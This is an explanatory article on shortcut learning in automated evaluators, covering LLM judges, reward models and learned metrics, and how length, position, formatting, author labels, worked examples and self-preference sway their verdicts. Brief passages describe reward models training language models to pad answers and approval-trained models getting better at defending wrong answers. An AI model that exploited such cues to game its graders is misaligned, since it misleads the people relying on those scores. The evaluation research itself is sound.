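# Shortcut learning in automated evaluators: finding spurious cues, and why a judge that ignores them can still be unreliable

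## Automated judges and the shortcuts they can learn

An automated evaluator is a model that grades the output of another model or a person. Developers use these evaluators when there are too many answers to mark by hand, but an evaluator can favor a long answer over a correct one. *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which OpenAI's language models ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose between a short and a long answer to the same question. When the short answer was correct and the long one wrong, ChatGPT consistently picked the long one, and GPT-4 did so about a third of the time. When the long answer was correct, both models often faulted the short one in their written explanations because it would "only answer the question without any further details". The researchers had trouble finding the answer in those same long responses.

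Both models are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to evaluators in use now. But the same pairing is still used as a test item. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026), which concerns evaluators that handle images as well as text, pairs a correct response containing only "Final Answer: X" with a longer, persuasive but wrong chain of reasoning from a strong model.

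### Evaluators and their verdicts

The word *judge* covers three main kinds of evaluator. The most familiar is the prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and writes an assessment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which describes the model as an expert evaluator and instructs it to reason step by step before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Whoever runs the judge can change the criterion by rewriting a sentence.

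A reward model has no such sentence to rewrite. It reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, which developers then use to train another model or to select among its outputs. As *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out, the training data determine its criteria, and it usually gives no explanation with its number. The standard recipe, as Liu, Miao and colleagues describe it in *DynaCF* (2026), starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt x, one that somebody preferred (y⁺) and one that they rejected (y⁻). The model R gives each a number, and the difference is the margin:

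m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

Training then adjusts the model to make −log σ(m) as small as possible on average, where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. If both answers get the same number, the margin is 0, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to about 0.13 if it is in the right direction and raises it to about 2.13 if it is in the wrong one. The loss depends only on the two numbers and which answer won, not on why that answer won.

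The remaining kind, the learned metric, is usually a smaller model trained to reproduce human ratings on one task. Learned metrics are most common in machine translation, where the model typically reads the original sentence, a candidate translation and a human reference translation, and returns a score. Like a reward model, a learned metric gets its criterion from its training data, but people build it mainly to evaluate systems, whereas they build reward models to improve them.

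A judge's verdict is usually a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that judges can also return ranked lists, multiple-choice picks and written critiques. A pass or fail often comes from a checklist. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) has a model answer yes or no to each of ten items and then compares the total with a pass mark. Scores suit work where partial credit matters. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, the judge marks one student's solution at a time, using a rubric and a reference answer. Pairwise choice requires less of the judge, which only has to pick the better answer, and it is the usual way to collect preferences.

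Two scores can be converted into a pairwise choice, and a score with a pass mark can be converted into a pass or a fail. A pairwise choice can't be converted back into a score or a pass or fail, because it doesn't show whether either answer was good. If both answers are wrong and ties aren't allowed, even an excellent pairwise judge has to pick one.

### Shortcut learning

The quality a judge should measure under its given criterion is called the construct, a term from psychological testing. In the opening case, the construct is correctness, or something close to it, but the verdicts tracked length. Machine-learning researchers had seen this kind of substitution for years before anyone used language models as judges. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under the heading of shortcuts, which they define as decision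 rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to more demanding conditions. Some of these failures already had names, such as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

Geirhos and colleagues explain the mechanism with a toy problem in which a neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position, and nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the intended rule. All three rules also work on new pictures that follow the same pattern, so telling them apart requires pictures that break it. If stars appear where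 the moons used to be, the position rule fails, and if the sizes also vary, the pixel-counting rule fails too. The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned position, and it did no better than guessing once they controlled for position.

By 2020, a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays had become a classic real-world case of shortcut learning. It did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that appears in the image. Some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, so the classifier could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital system, with little information from the lungs.

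Shortcut learning requires two conditions. The data must contain a feature that correlates with the target closely enough to stand in for it, and the training procedure must accept any feature that works, as classifier training ordinarily does. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting more data rarely removes the correlation, since a large dataset can contain the same regularities as a small one.

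A reward model can learn length as a shortcut for quality. It is trained on preference pairs, and if the preferred answers tend to be longer, it can lower its loss by favouring either longer answers or more correct ones. Sometimes the labels themselves favour longer answers that are worse, and a model that fits those labels well learns to do the same. For example, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces an item whose reference label gives a correct one-word "no" a score of 2 and a longer jumble of unrelated questions a score of 4.

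The parallel with shortcut learning is looser for a prompted judge. Usually nobody has trained it on the specific grading task, so there is no single data set to search for the misleading regularity. An investigator can instead observe whether the judge's verdict changes with some feature of the input while the quality of the answer stays the same.

### The main cues

A cue is a feature of the input that the judge can detect, whether or not it is relevant to the construct. A cue is spurious if it correlates with the construct in some data but is not part of it under the stated criterion. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious cue and works only while that correlation holds. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the criterion. Tone, for example, is irrelevant when grading arithmetic but central when grading politeness.

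Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, list position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference bias as already documented. They study the effect of labels about who wrote an answer and when. After each answer, they add a short sentence attributing it to, for example, an expert or a language model, then swap the labels without changing the answers. The labels are invented, so they carry no information about either answer.

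| Cue | What can vary while the quality of the answers stays the same | Usual name for the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which of two answers comes first in the prompt | Position bias |
| Length | How many words an answer spends on the same content | Verbosity or length bias |
| Formatting and tone | Bullet lists, bold type, stock phrases, a formal or casual register | Style or format bias |
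| Claimed author or date | A label such as "expert" or "language model", 1950 or 2025 | Source bias, recency bias |
| Resemblance to the judge's own writing | Whether the judge, or a model like it, wrote the answer | Self-preference bias |
| Wording of the instructions | Two phrasings of the same criterion | Prompt sensitivity |

Order matters only when the judge sees more than one answer. Unlike the other cues, the wording of the instructions lies entirely outside the answers, and it can shift every verdict in a batch. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes consistency across prompt variants one of its basic requirements for a judge. Running the same prompt several times can't replace this check because, as Zhu observes, repeated runs under one phrasing measure only the randomness in how the model generates text. A judge that gives the same verdict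 on every run can still change it when the prompt is reworded.

### Reliability and validity

Psychological testing has long distinguished between an instrument's reliability, which is whether it gives stable results, and its validity, which is whether it measures what it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) applies this distinction to automated judges, using the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading. Suppose it is stuck at 20 °C. Its readings always agree, even if someone paints the case, turns it upside down or hands it to another person. It is correct when the temperature happens to be 20 °C, but it isn't valid, because it would show the same reading in a furnace.

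A judge that approves every answer will pass every test for spurious cues, because reordering the answers, padding them or relabelling their authors never changes its verdict. These tests therefore need to be paired with a check that the verdict changes when the quality does. Chen and colleagues formalise the two properties as invariance and sensitivity. The opposite failure, a judge whose verdicts vary at random, is easier to spot. Such a judge can't be valid either, so some stability is necessary but not sufficient.

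A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high ranks days correctly from cold to warm but gets the freezing point wrong. Similarly, a judge that adds a point to every score makes the right pairwise choices but the wrong pass/fail decisions near the pass mark. This is one reason Chen and colleagues follow modern test theory in treating validity as a property of an interpretation of the scores rather than of the instrument alone.

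Reliability often appears as a single figure, and the figure needs some care. In classical test theory it is a ratio:

reliability = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

On this reading, a value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences among the answers and 30% is error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats anything above 0.7 as acceptable and takes a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that the ratio depends on which answers the judge happened to score. An invented example supports his objection. The same judge scores two sets of answers, and its errors have a variance of 1 on both. If true quality has a variance of 4 in the first set, reliability there is 4/5, or 0.8. If the answers in the second set are closer in quality, with a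 variance of 1, reliability falls to 1/2, or 0.5.

Zhu's objection is stronger for studies that run one judge under one prompt. Because the same judge and prompt produce every verdict, the judge's errors are mixed with the differences among answers and checklist items, and no coefficient calculated from those verdicts alone can separate them. Separating them requires either accepted correct answers for comparison or deliberate variation in the judge or its instructions. The welded thermometer has no reliability coefficient, because the coefficient is a share of the variance in the readings and its readings never vary. It is reliable only in the plainer sense of being stable.

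### What the verdicts decide

How much a judge's errors matter depends on how its verdicts are used. One common use is comparing systems. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists automatic model evaluation first among the applications of pairwise judges. Errors that affect both systems equally tend to average out over many questions, but the bias from a spurious cue does not if one system displays the cue more than the other. If one chatbot habitually writes longer answers, a judge that favors length gives it a small advantage in every comparison, and adding more questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

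Judges also label data and filter out poor items, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. Individual mistakes matter in this work, and the two kinds of error have different consequences. Somebody may eventually notice a bad item left in the data set, but usually nobody looks through the discards for good ones. The errors also differ at a deployment gate, where passing answers go to users and the stakes are higher, because a false pass delivers a bad answer while a false fail means another attempt.

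Automated judges most need to be reliable when their scores are used as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's outputs, and training shifts the language model toward outputs that score higher, even when spurious cues raised the score. A slight bias toward length would misplace a few systems on a leaderboard, which doesn't change the answers it ranks, while the same bias in a reward model can train a language model to pad everything it writes.

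## Telling a spurious cue from a sign of quality

Before testing a judge for spurious cues, an auditor has to decide which cues are spurious under the stated criterion. Chen and colleagues approach this by classifying an edit as changing the construct if it changes the correct verdict, and as preserving the construct if it doesn't. For example, rewriting a formal paragraph in a casual style without changing its claims preserves the construct for a judge of accuracy but changes it for a judge of tone.

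The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it changes the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues work with scientific claims that may go beyond their evidence. If a claim says that a method improves performance in "this basin", changing the phrase to "all basins" replaces one word and adds one letter, but it turns a supported claim into an unsupported one. An editor can also rewrite a whole paragraph without changing any of its claims. The correct verdict depends on the evidence behind the claim, so the text alone isn't enough to classify an edit. Chen and colleagues therefore had people decide which edits changed the correct verdict, and required at least 75% agreement. Using a model to decide would have meant testing one model against another model's verdicts.

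### Page's trins and proxes

Researchers who graded essays by computer ran into the same problem in the 1960s. Ellis Page coined two terms for it in 1966 and explained them the next year in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*. A *trin* is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as apt word choice. A *prox* is something a computer can measure as an approximation or correlate of a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

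In Page's first trial, at least four teachers rated each of 272 school essays. A program then measured 30 "proxes", or measurable stand-ins for qualities of writing, and weighted them to predict the ratings. The number of commas had a correlation of 0.34 with the teachers' ratings, essay length 0.32 and average word length 0.51. Together, the 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71. In a separate check on other students' essays, the program agreed with four human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

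Commas don't make an essay good, though they may be more common in the complex sentences that abler students write. A longer essay, however, may contain more ideas. Education Week (1995) used length as its example of a prox, since raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Someone deciding what a judge should ignore needs to know why a prox works, even though the reason hardly matters for predicting ratings.

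### Four relations between a cue and quality

The simplest case is a cue unrelated to quality. If someone shuffles two answers at random before showing them to a judge, their order has nothing to do with which is better. In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. Here, the only arrow from order leads to the verdict, and that effect should be removed entirely.

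Formatting and quality often have a common cause in the writer's ability. Able writers tend to lay out their answers well and get their facts right, but adding headings to a wrong answer doesn't make it right. The aim is to remove the effect of formatting on the verdict. Some correlation between the two should remain, because even a judge that looked only at correctness would give well-formatted answers higher marks on average. A judge would have to penalise good formatting to bring the correlation to zero in such data.

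Longer answers are often better because the extra words can add correct content, but padding adds only words. The auditor therefore wants to remove any direct effect of word count on the judge's score while keeping the effect of the content. A statistical correction for length, such as a length-controlled win rate, can remove both effects if it doesn't distinguish between them.

A cue can also be part of the criterion. If a user asks for an answer in under 50 words, length directly affects quality, so a 200-word answer is worse because it is long. A judge should take length into account in this case, and its effect on the score should not be removed.

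The same cue can relate differently to quality in different tasks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers in mathematical reasoning, whereas reward models are usually criticized for favoring longer answers. The comparison used preferred answers to many different problems, so difficulty could explain both the length and the lower scores. Harder problems need longer solutions, and the reward models may score those solutions lower for reasons other than length. An auditor who assumed that length always raises scores would have corrected the scores in the wrong direction.

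### An observational definition

Causal arrows are hard to verify, so Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a spurious feature by what an observer could see in a fixed collection of answers, if the observer knew how good each one really was. Let x be the prompt, y an answer and R(x, y) its true reward, meaning its actual quality. Let φ₁ to φ_K be the features on the auditor's list, such as length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Feature φᵢ is spurious in that collection if

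E[R | x, φⱼ for all j ≠ i, φᵢ] = E[R | x, φⱼ for all j ≠ i]

A feature φᵢ is spurious if, once the prompt and all the other features are known, knowing φᵢ as well doesn't change the expected true reward. Suppose that among answers to one prompt, those that make three correct points deserve 7 out of 10 on average, whether they are long or short, and those that make five deserve 9, again regardless of length. Length is spurious here, even though long answers deserve a higher score on average overall because they more often make five points.

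If the auditor takes the number of correct points off the list, long answers deserve higher marks than short ones that match them on the remaining features. Length then counts as relevant, although the answers haven't changed. Formatting can also pass as relevant if nothing on the list captures correctness or the writer's ability. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and call their definition conservative. It generally classes length as relevant because longer answers can be more comprehensive.

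The definition also requires answers that differ in one feature and match on the rest. Such answers are hard to get for a feature like exclamation mark count, because a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. If a feature always followed from the others, knowing it would add no information, and it would count as spurious whatever its effect.

In the causal version, a feature is spurious if it has no direct effect on true reward, so any effect it has passes through other features on the list. The two versions agree only under strong assumptions, including that nothing unmeasured influences both the features and the reward.

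Preference data alone can't show whether a feature makes an answer better or only tends to accompany better answers, because they record which answer someone chose, not how good either one was. Suppose that in every training pair, the winner makes one more correct statement than the loser and is also 50 words longer. If one reward model gives a point per correct statement and another gives a point per 50 words, both will assign every pair the same margin and so have the same loss. Separating them requires either changing the length while holding the content fixed or making assumptions that can't be tested with the preference data.

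An edit meant to test one feature of a text can mislead if it also changes others. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a rewrite was supposed to change only whether a text began with a vowel, but it also removed some typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. *RATE* compares the two rewrites, which cancels out such side effects. On that basis, the paper suggests that the apparent length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of cruder comparisons.

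### How much of the length effect is information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them against its own ordinary answers, so an answer of equal quality should win half the time. The same answer pasted three times in a row won less than half the time, and answers filled with broad, unrelated details did much worse. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detail, relevance and logic raised the win rate from 50% to 70.16%.

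This is good evidence that the judge was not simply counting words, but weaker evidence that it was rewarding quality. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and a false statement can be as unpredictable as a true one. Triple repetition is also an obvious defect, so a judge that penalises it may still reward subtler padding.

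Other results collected by Lamparth and colleagues also suggest that the link between length and quality is partly legitimate. The scores of a reward model that had not been corrected for length rose with length at first but levelled off after roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), as they might if later words added less. Two methods of removing length's influence from reward models lowered their agreement with annotators and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. Removing that influence can also push training toward another cue, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution.

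But informativeness can itself be a spurious cue. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges of answers about images. In the original benchmark, the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of cases, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. Informativeness is a sign of quality when the criterion is completeness, but a judge of correctness has to check whether the information is true.

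### Word overlap, perplexity and length in learned metrics

Learned metrics had the same problem before prompted judges became common. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined metrics that score a text without comparing it to a human reference. Two of these, FactCC and DAE, check whether a summary is faithful, meaning that it contains only what the article supports. Using human ratings of 16 summarization systems on news articles, Durmus and colleagues compared the two metrics with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article.

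| Metric | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with density | Pairs of systems ranked correctly | Same, among faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 | 78.87% | 38.26% |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 | 80.39% | 37.88% |
| Density alone | Similar to DAE | – | 81.01% | 40.45% |
| Retrained to ignore density | – | 0.28 | 85.27% | 59.20% |

Both learned metrics correlated more strongly with density than with human judgments, and density alone predicted those judgments about as well as the better metric did. If density's correlation with human judgments was also 0.38, DAE's correlation with them would be only about 0.15 after controlling for density, by a rough calculation.

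These correlations don't prove that either metric relied on copying, and Durmus and colleagues say only that the metrics may have. The last column is stronger evidence. It covers systems that copied little and that people rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, so density could no longer separate good systems from bad. Both metrics ranked fewer than half of the pairs of these systems correctly. Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric so that density was hard to recover from its internal representation of the text, and it ranked 59.20% of the pairs correctly.

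A summary made of copied sentences has fewer chances to go wrong, so copying can contribute to faithfulness, whereas order is unrelated to quality. Durmus and colleagues still call density, a measure of copying, spurious because it doesn't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

For dialogue, Durmus and colleagues used length and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the words are to a language model. Neither takes account of the conversation a reply belongs to. On the TopicalChat dataset, the two together agreed with human ratings significantly better than any of three learned metrics, the best of which had a correlation of 0.32. On PersonaChat, the best metric had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings and 0.51 with length. Durmus and colleagues recommend comparing every new metric with simple measures like these. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference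 Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) reports such a comparison for its own metric.

### Human preference as the standard

Durmus and colleagues took human scores as the standard. This is reasonable for faithfulness, where raters can check a summary against its article, but more controversial for general helpfulness. If people prefer longer answers, a judge that also prefers them could be accurate or biased.

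The case for calling it accurate is that judges usually stand in for people. Page argued that if expert ratings are an acceptable goal for essay grading, his program had already reached it. A company choosing a chatbot for the public has good reason to learn which one the public prefers, and readers may want the extra detail in longer answers. On this view, an auditor who corrects for length is replacing the users' taste with the auditor's own.

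The opposing argument is that the correctness of a verdict doesn't depend on what raters like. Chen and colleagues treat correctness as a fact about a claim and its evidence, one that annotators help to establish but don't create. Annotators are also fallible. Lamparth and colleagues cite findings that people reward answers that match their beliefs and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. In one study they cite, models trained on human approval became better at defending wrong answers, and approval rose while correctness barely changed. Chen and colleagues recovered 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, from surface form alone.

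Human standards also differ. Lamparth and colleagues report an analysis of two preference datasets in which the rule "prefer neutrality to information" matched 58.0% of the relevant human choices in one and 40.8% in the other. A judge can also favor length more than people do. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 chose the more verbose answer while people chose the concise one.

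The two sides are partly arguing about different constructs. If the rubric is for correctness, people's preference for longer answers doesn't justify the judge's. If the aim is to predict what users will choose, the judge should be compared with people on the same pairs. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of human choices in the Chatbot Arena dataset. A judge that chose the longer answer in 75% of those pairs would be biased even as a predictor of preference.

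Matching human judgments is riskier when the judge's scores are used as a training reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in its data. In that case, it is safer to specify what length is supposed to contribute and reward that directly.

### A worked specification

Suppose a shop uses a judge to check its customer-service chatbot's answers about returns. An answer passes the rubric if all its statements agree with the shop's policy, it gives both the deadline and the refund method, and it is no longer than 120 words. The policy lets customers return most items within 30 days.

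An auditor can sort cues for this rubric into three classes. A cue *must not matter* if it has no legitimate way to affect the verdict. This class includes cues unrelated to quality and cues that only share a cause with it. A cue *may matter* if it can convey something the rubric requires, but it should affect the verdict only through what it conveys. A cue *must matter* if the rubric itself depends on it.

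| Cue | Relation to quality | Class | Edit and correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming the author | None | Must not matter | Change "language model" to "senior adviser": same verdict |
| Bullet points and bold type | Common cause | Must not matter | Turn a list into plain sentences: same verdict |
| Length up to 120 words | Carrier | May matter | Pad an answer that lacks the deadline: still fails. Add the deadline instead: can pass |
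| Wording copied from the policy | Carrier | May matter | Paraphrase a correct quotation accurately: still passes |
| Length over 120 words | Part of the criterion | Must matter | Extend a passing answer to 130 words: fails |
| Quantifiers such as "most" and "all" | Part of the criterion | Must matter | Change "most items" to "all items": fails |

Length appears twice in the table because it affects the verdict only when an answer crosses the word limit. Adding one word to a 120-word answer can make it fail, while a complete rewrite that stays accurate and within the limit should still pass. The table omits register because the rubric doesn't mention it, so register must not affect the verdict. If the shop added a requirement for a courteous tone, any change of register that made an answer rude would have to change the verdict.

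The auditor should complete the table before looking at the judge's verdicts, because a changed verdict is easy to justify afterwards. If two people classify a cue differently, the rubric probably needs another sentence to cover it.

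## How cues come to influence a verdict

A cue can come to influence a verdict during training, when a reward model learns which features predict the preferred answer, or later, through the contents of a judge's prompt.

### Weight gained in training

Reward models usually minimise the loss described earlier, −log σ(m), where m is the winner's score minus the loser's. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry loss, after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of correct statements and the length. Let dₖ be the winner's value of feature k minus the loser's, and wₖ the weight on that feature. Then

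m = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

and each training step changes the weight wₖ in proportion to

(1 − σ(m)) · dₖ

The first factor is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. It is the same for every feature of the pair, so the weights on correct statements and on word count each change in proportion to how much more of that feature the winner has. If all the weights start at zero, the first step raises the weight of every feature that winners have more of on average.

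In the Chatbot Arena data mentioned earlier, people chose the longer answer about 57% of the time. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring that answer about 0.28 higher, because σ(0.28) is about 0.57. This would reduce the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.683, but the formula has no penalty for using length to achieve even that small reduction.

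*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses direct preference optimization, which applies the same loss to the probabilities that a language model gives its own answers. The paper describes two ways for a cue to gain weight. The cue may predict the winner directly, as length does here, or it may correlate with differences in real quality and so partly predict the winner. Both depend on the kind of pairs in the data, not on their number.

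Liu and colleagues trained a reward model with the plain loss, starting from the small language model Qwen3-4B, and tested it on RM-Bench, which sorts its pairs by difficulty. The model chose correctly in 91.3% of the easy pairs but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide. Guessing would have scored about 50% on the hard pairs, so the lower score suggests that cues were strong enough to pull the model toward the wrong answer. A version with twice as many parameters scored 49.8% on the hard pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

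### When quality is hard to read

The weight a judge gives a cue depends on how well it can measure quality without that cue. In an invented example, quality q and a cue c both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The judge can't observe q directly, but it gets a reading r = q + e, where the error e has variance v and is unrelated to q and c. It estimates quality as a·r + b·c.

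The weights with the smallest average squared error are those for which the estimate has the same covariance with r, and with c, as quality itself does:

(1 + v)a + 0.5b = 1

0.5a + b = 0.5

The solution is a = 0.75/(0.75 + v) and b = 0.5v/(0.75 + v).

| | Quality easy to read (v = 0.25) | Quality hard to read (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reading | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Weight on the cue | 0.125 | 0.42 |
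| Correlation of the estimate with quality | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Same, using the reading alone | 0.89 | 0.45 |

With a perfect reading (v = 0), the cue would get no weight, even though it would still correlate with quality. As the reading gets worse, the best estimate gives the cue more weight. At v = 4, raising the cue by one standard deviation without improving the answer raises the estimate as much as improving quality by about 2.7 standard deviations would.

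That makes the judge easy to fool, but its estimate is still the best available from these two inputs. When v = 4, removing the cue lowers the judge's correlation with quality from about 0.61 to 0.45. Padding no longer affects the score, but the judge's assessment of the content is no more accurate than before. Using the cue alone would give a slightly higher correlation, 0.5.

All of this holds only while the cue keeps its correlation with quality. If the judge applies the same weights to answers in which the cue is unrelated to quality, its estimate has a correlation with quality of only 0.29, which is lower than if it had never used the cue. If weaker answers tend to have more of the cue, so that the cue's correlation with quality is −0.5, the estimate's correlation with quality falls to about −0.11, and the judge tends to prefer the worse answers.

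The example uses squared error rather than the preference loss, but the same trade-off applies to a reward model with noisy access to quality. The example is only an analogy for a prompted judge not trained on the grading task. Such a judge may have learned similar associations from its general training, but the prompt also adds other cues.

### Cues that enter through the prompt

A prompted judge computes its verdict from everything in the prompt, including things nobody meant as evidence, such as the order of two answers. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran 50 judges with publicly available weights on eight sets of human-labelled pairs and averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders to cancel the effect of position. Accuracy rose on seven of the eight sets, in one case from 0.690 to 0.815.

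The exception was a part of the benchmark LLMBar in which the answer that looks better is deliberately the worse one. Accuracy there fell from 0.483 to 0.456. Mukherjee and Sitaram attribute the drop to length bias that position bias had partly masked. Picking the longer answer is usually wrong on these pairs, so a judge does better picking by position, which is right about half the time.

Metadata in the prompt, such as the invented author and date labels mentioned earlier, can also shift a verdict. So can the worked examples that developers include to show the judge how to grade, because each example comes with a verdict and language models tend to pick up the balance of labels in their examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which had to accept or reject short answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference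 answers. Each prompt contained four worked examples, and the number of acceptances among them varied. The model judged the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout, so only the examples could have changed its verdicts.

| Acceptances among the four examples | Answers accepted on NExT-QA (people accepted 56.5%) | Answers accepted on MSVD-QA (people accepted 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
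| 2 | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 (a different set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

When the prompt included three examples of accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Three examples of rejected answers produced no matching drop. A developer who chose mostly good answers as examples could therefore inflate every system's score without noticing.

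The usual check, agreement with human verdicts, might not reveal this leniency either. On NExT-QA, 63.5% of the lenient judge's verdicts matched the human ones, compared with 59% to 68.5% for the other three sets of examples. The judge made about as many errors as before, but nearly all of them now favored the system under test, with 66 answers wrongly accepted and 7 wrongly rejected.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased toward acceptance, so examples of accepted answers lead it to accept borderline ones, while examples of rejected answers must first offset the bias. They could have tested this by recording how close the judge's decisions were, but they didn't. The NExT-QA results don't show this bias, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did when its examples were balanced.

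The asymmetry also rests on a single set of examples with three acceptances, and that set had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues think the mix is unlikely to explain a jump of this size, since the judge's acceptance rate varied by only about 9 points across question types. In another test with one example per prompt, accepting examples again raised acceptance rates, by 5 to 7 points. This evidence is weaker because the model writing the answers was also given the examples. It is still unclear whether the effect extends to larger judges, or to scores and pairwise choices.

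### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model often does write the better answer, and a raw comparison counts its correct preference for that answer as bias.

One proposed mechanism is familiarity. A language model gives high probability to the kind of text it tends to write, so its own answers have low perplexity for it. If low perplexity raises a score, the judge will favor its own answers without recognising them. The main alternative is that the judge recognises its own writing, at least in the sense that its verdict depends on who wrote the answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces both ideas to papers from 2024. One of those papers found that models better at identifying their own output also favored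 it more.

Before asking what causes self-preference, an investigator has to separate it from deserved preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) does this by subtracting a "gold" judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answer an 8 and the gold judgment is 7, the excess is 1, no matter how weak the competing answers are. The gold judgments came from a panel of three other models, so the correction depends on that panel.

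Tasks with checkable answers avoid that dependence. On such tasks, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favored their own answers more, but much of this preference was deserved. Judges also sometimes preferred their own wrong answers, particularly on questions they had trouble answering.

Incompetence could explain those cases as well as bias. A model that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and will sometimes choose its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this with a swap. They start with comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the inferior one, then replace that answer with an inferior answer from another model. If s is the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer, the measure of self-preference is

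s(judge's own answer) − s(another model's answer)

Their results for the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, show how much the control matters.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for another model's (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

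The smallest model voted for its own inferior answers half the time, but it voted for another model's inferior answers just as often, so it was probably guessing. The larger models made fewer such mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes depended on whose answer it was. Without the other model's answers as a control, the smallest model would have looked the most biased and the largest the least.

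Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies in this way, and half of the self-preference results were no longer statistically significant. They also attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference, on average, to the judges' uncertainty. However, they give the same number for a different quantity in their abstract, so the individual comparisons are safer evidence. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

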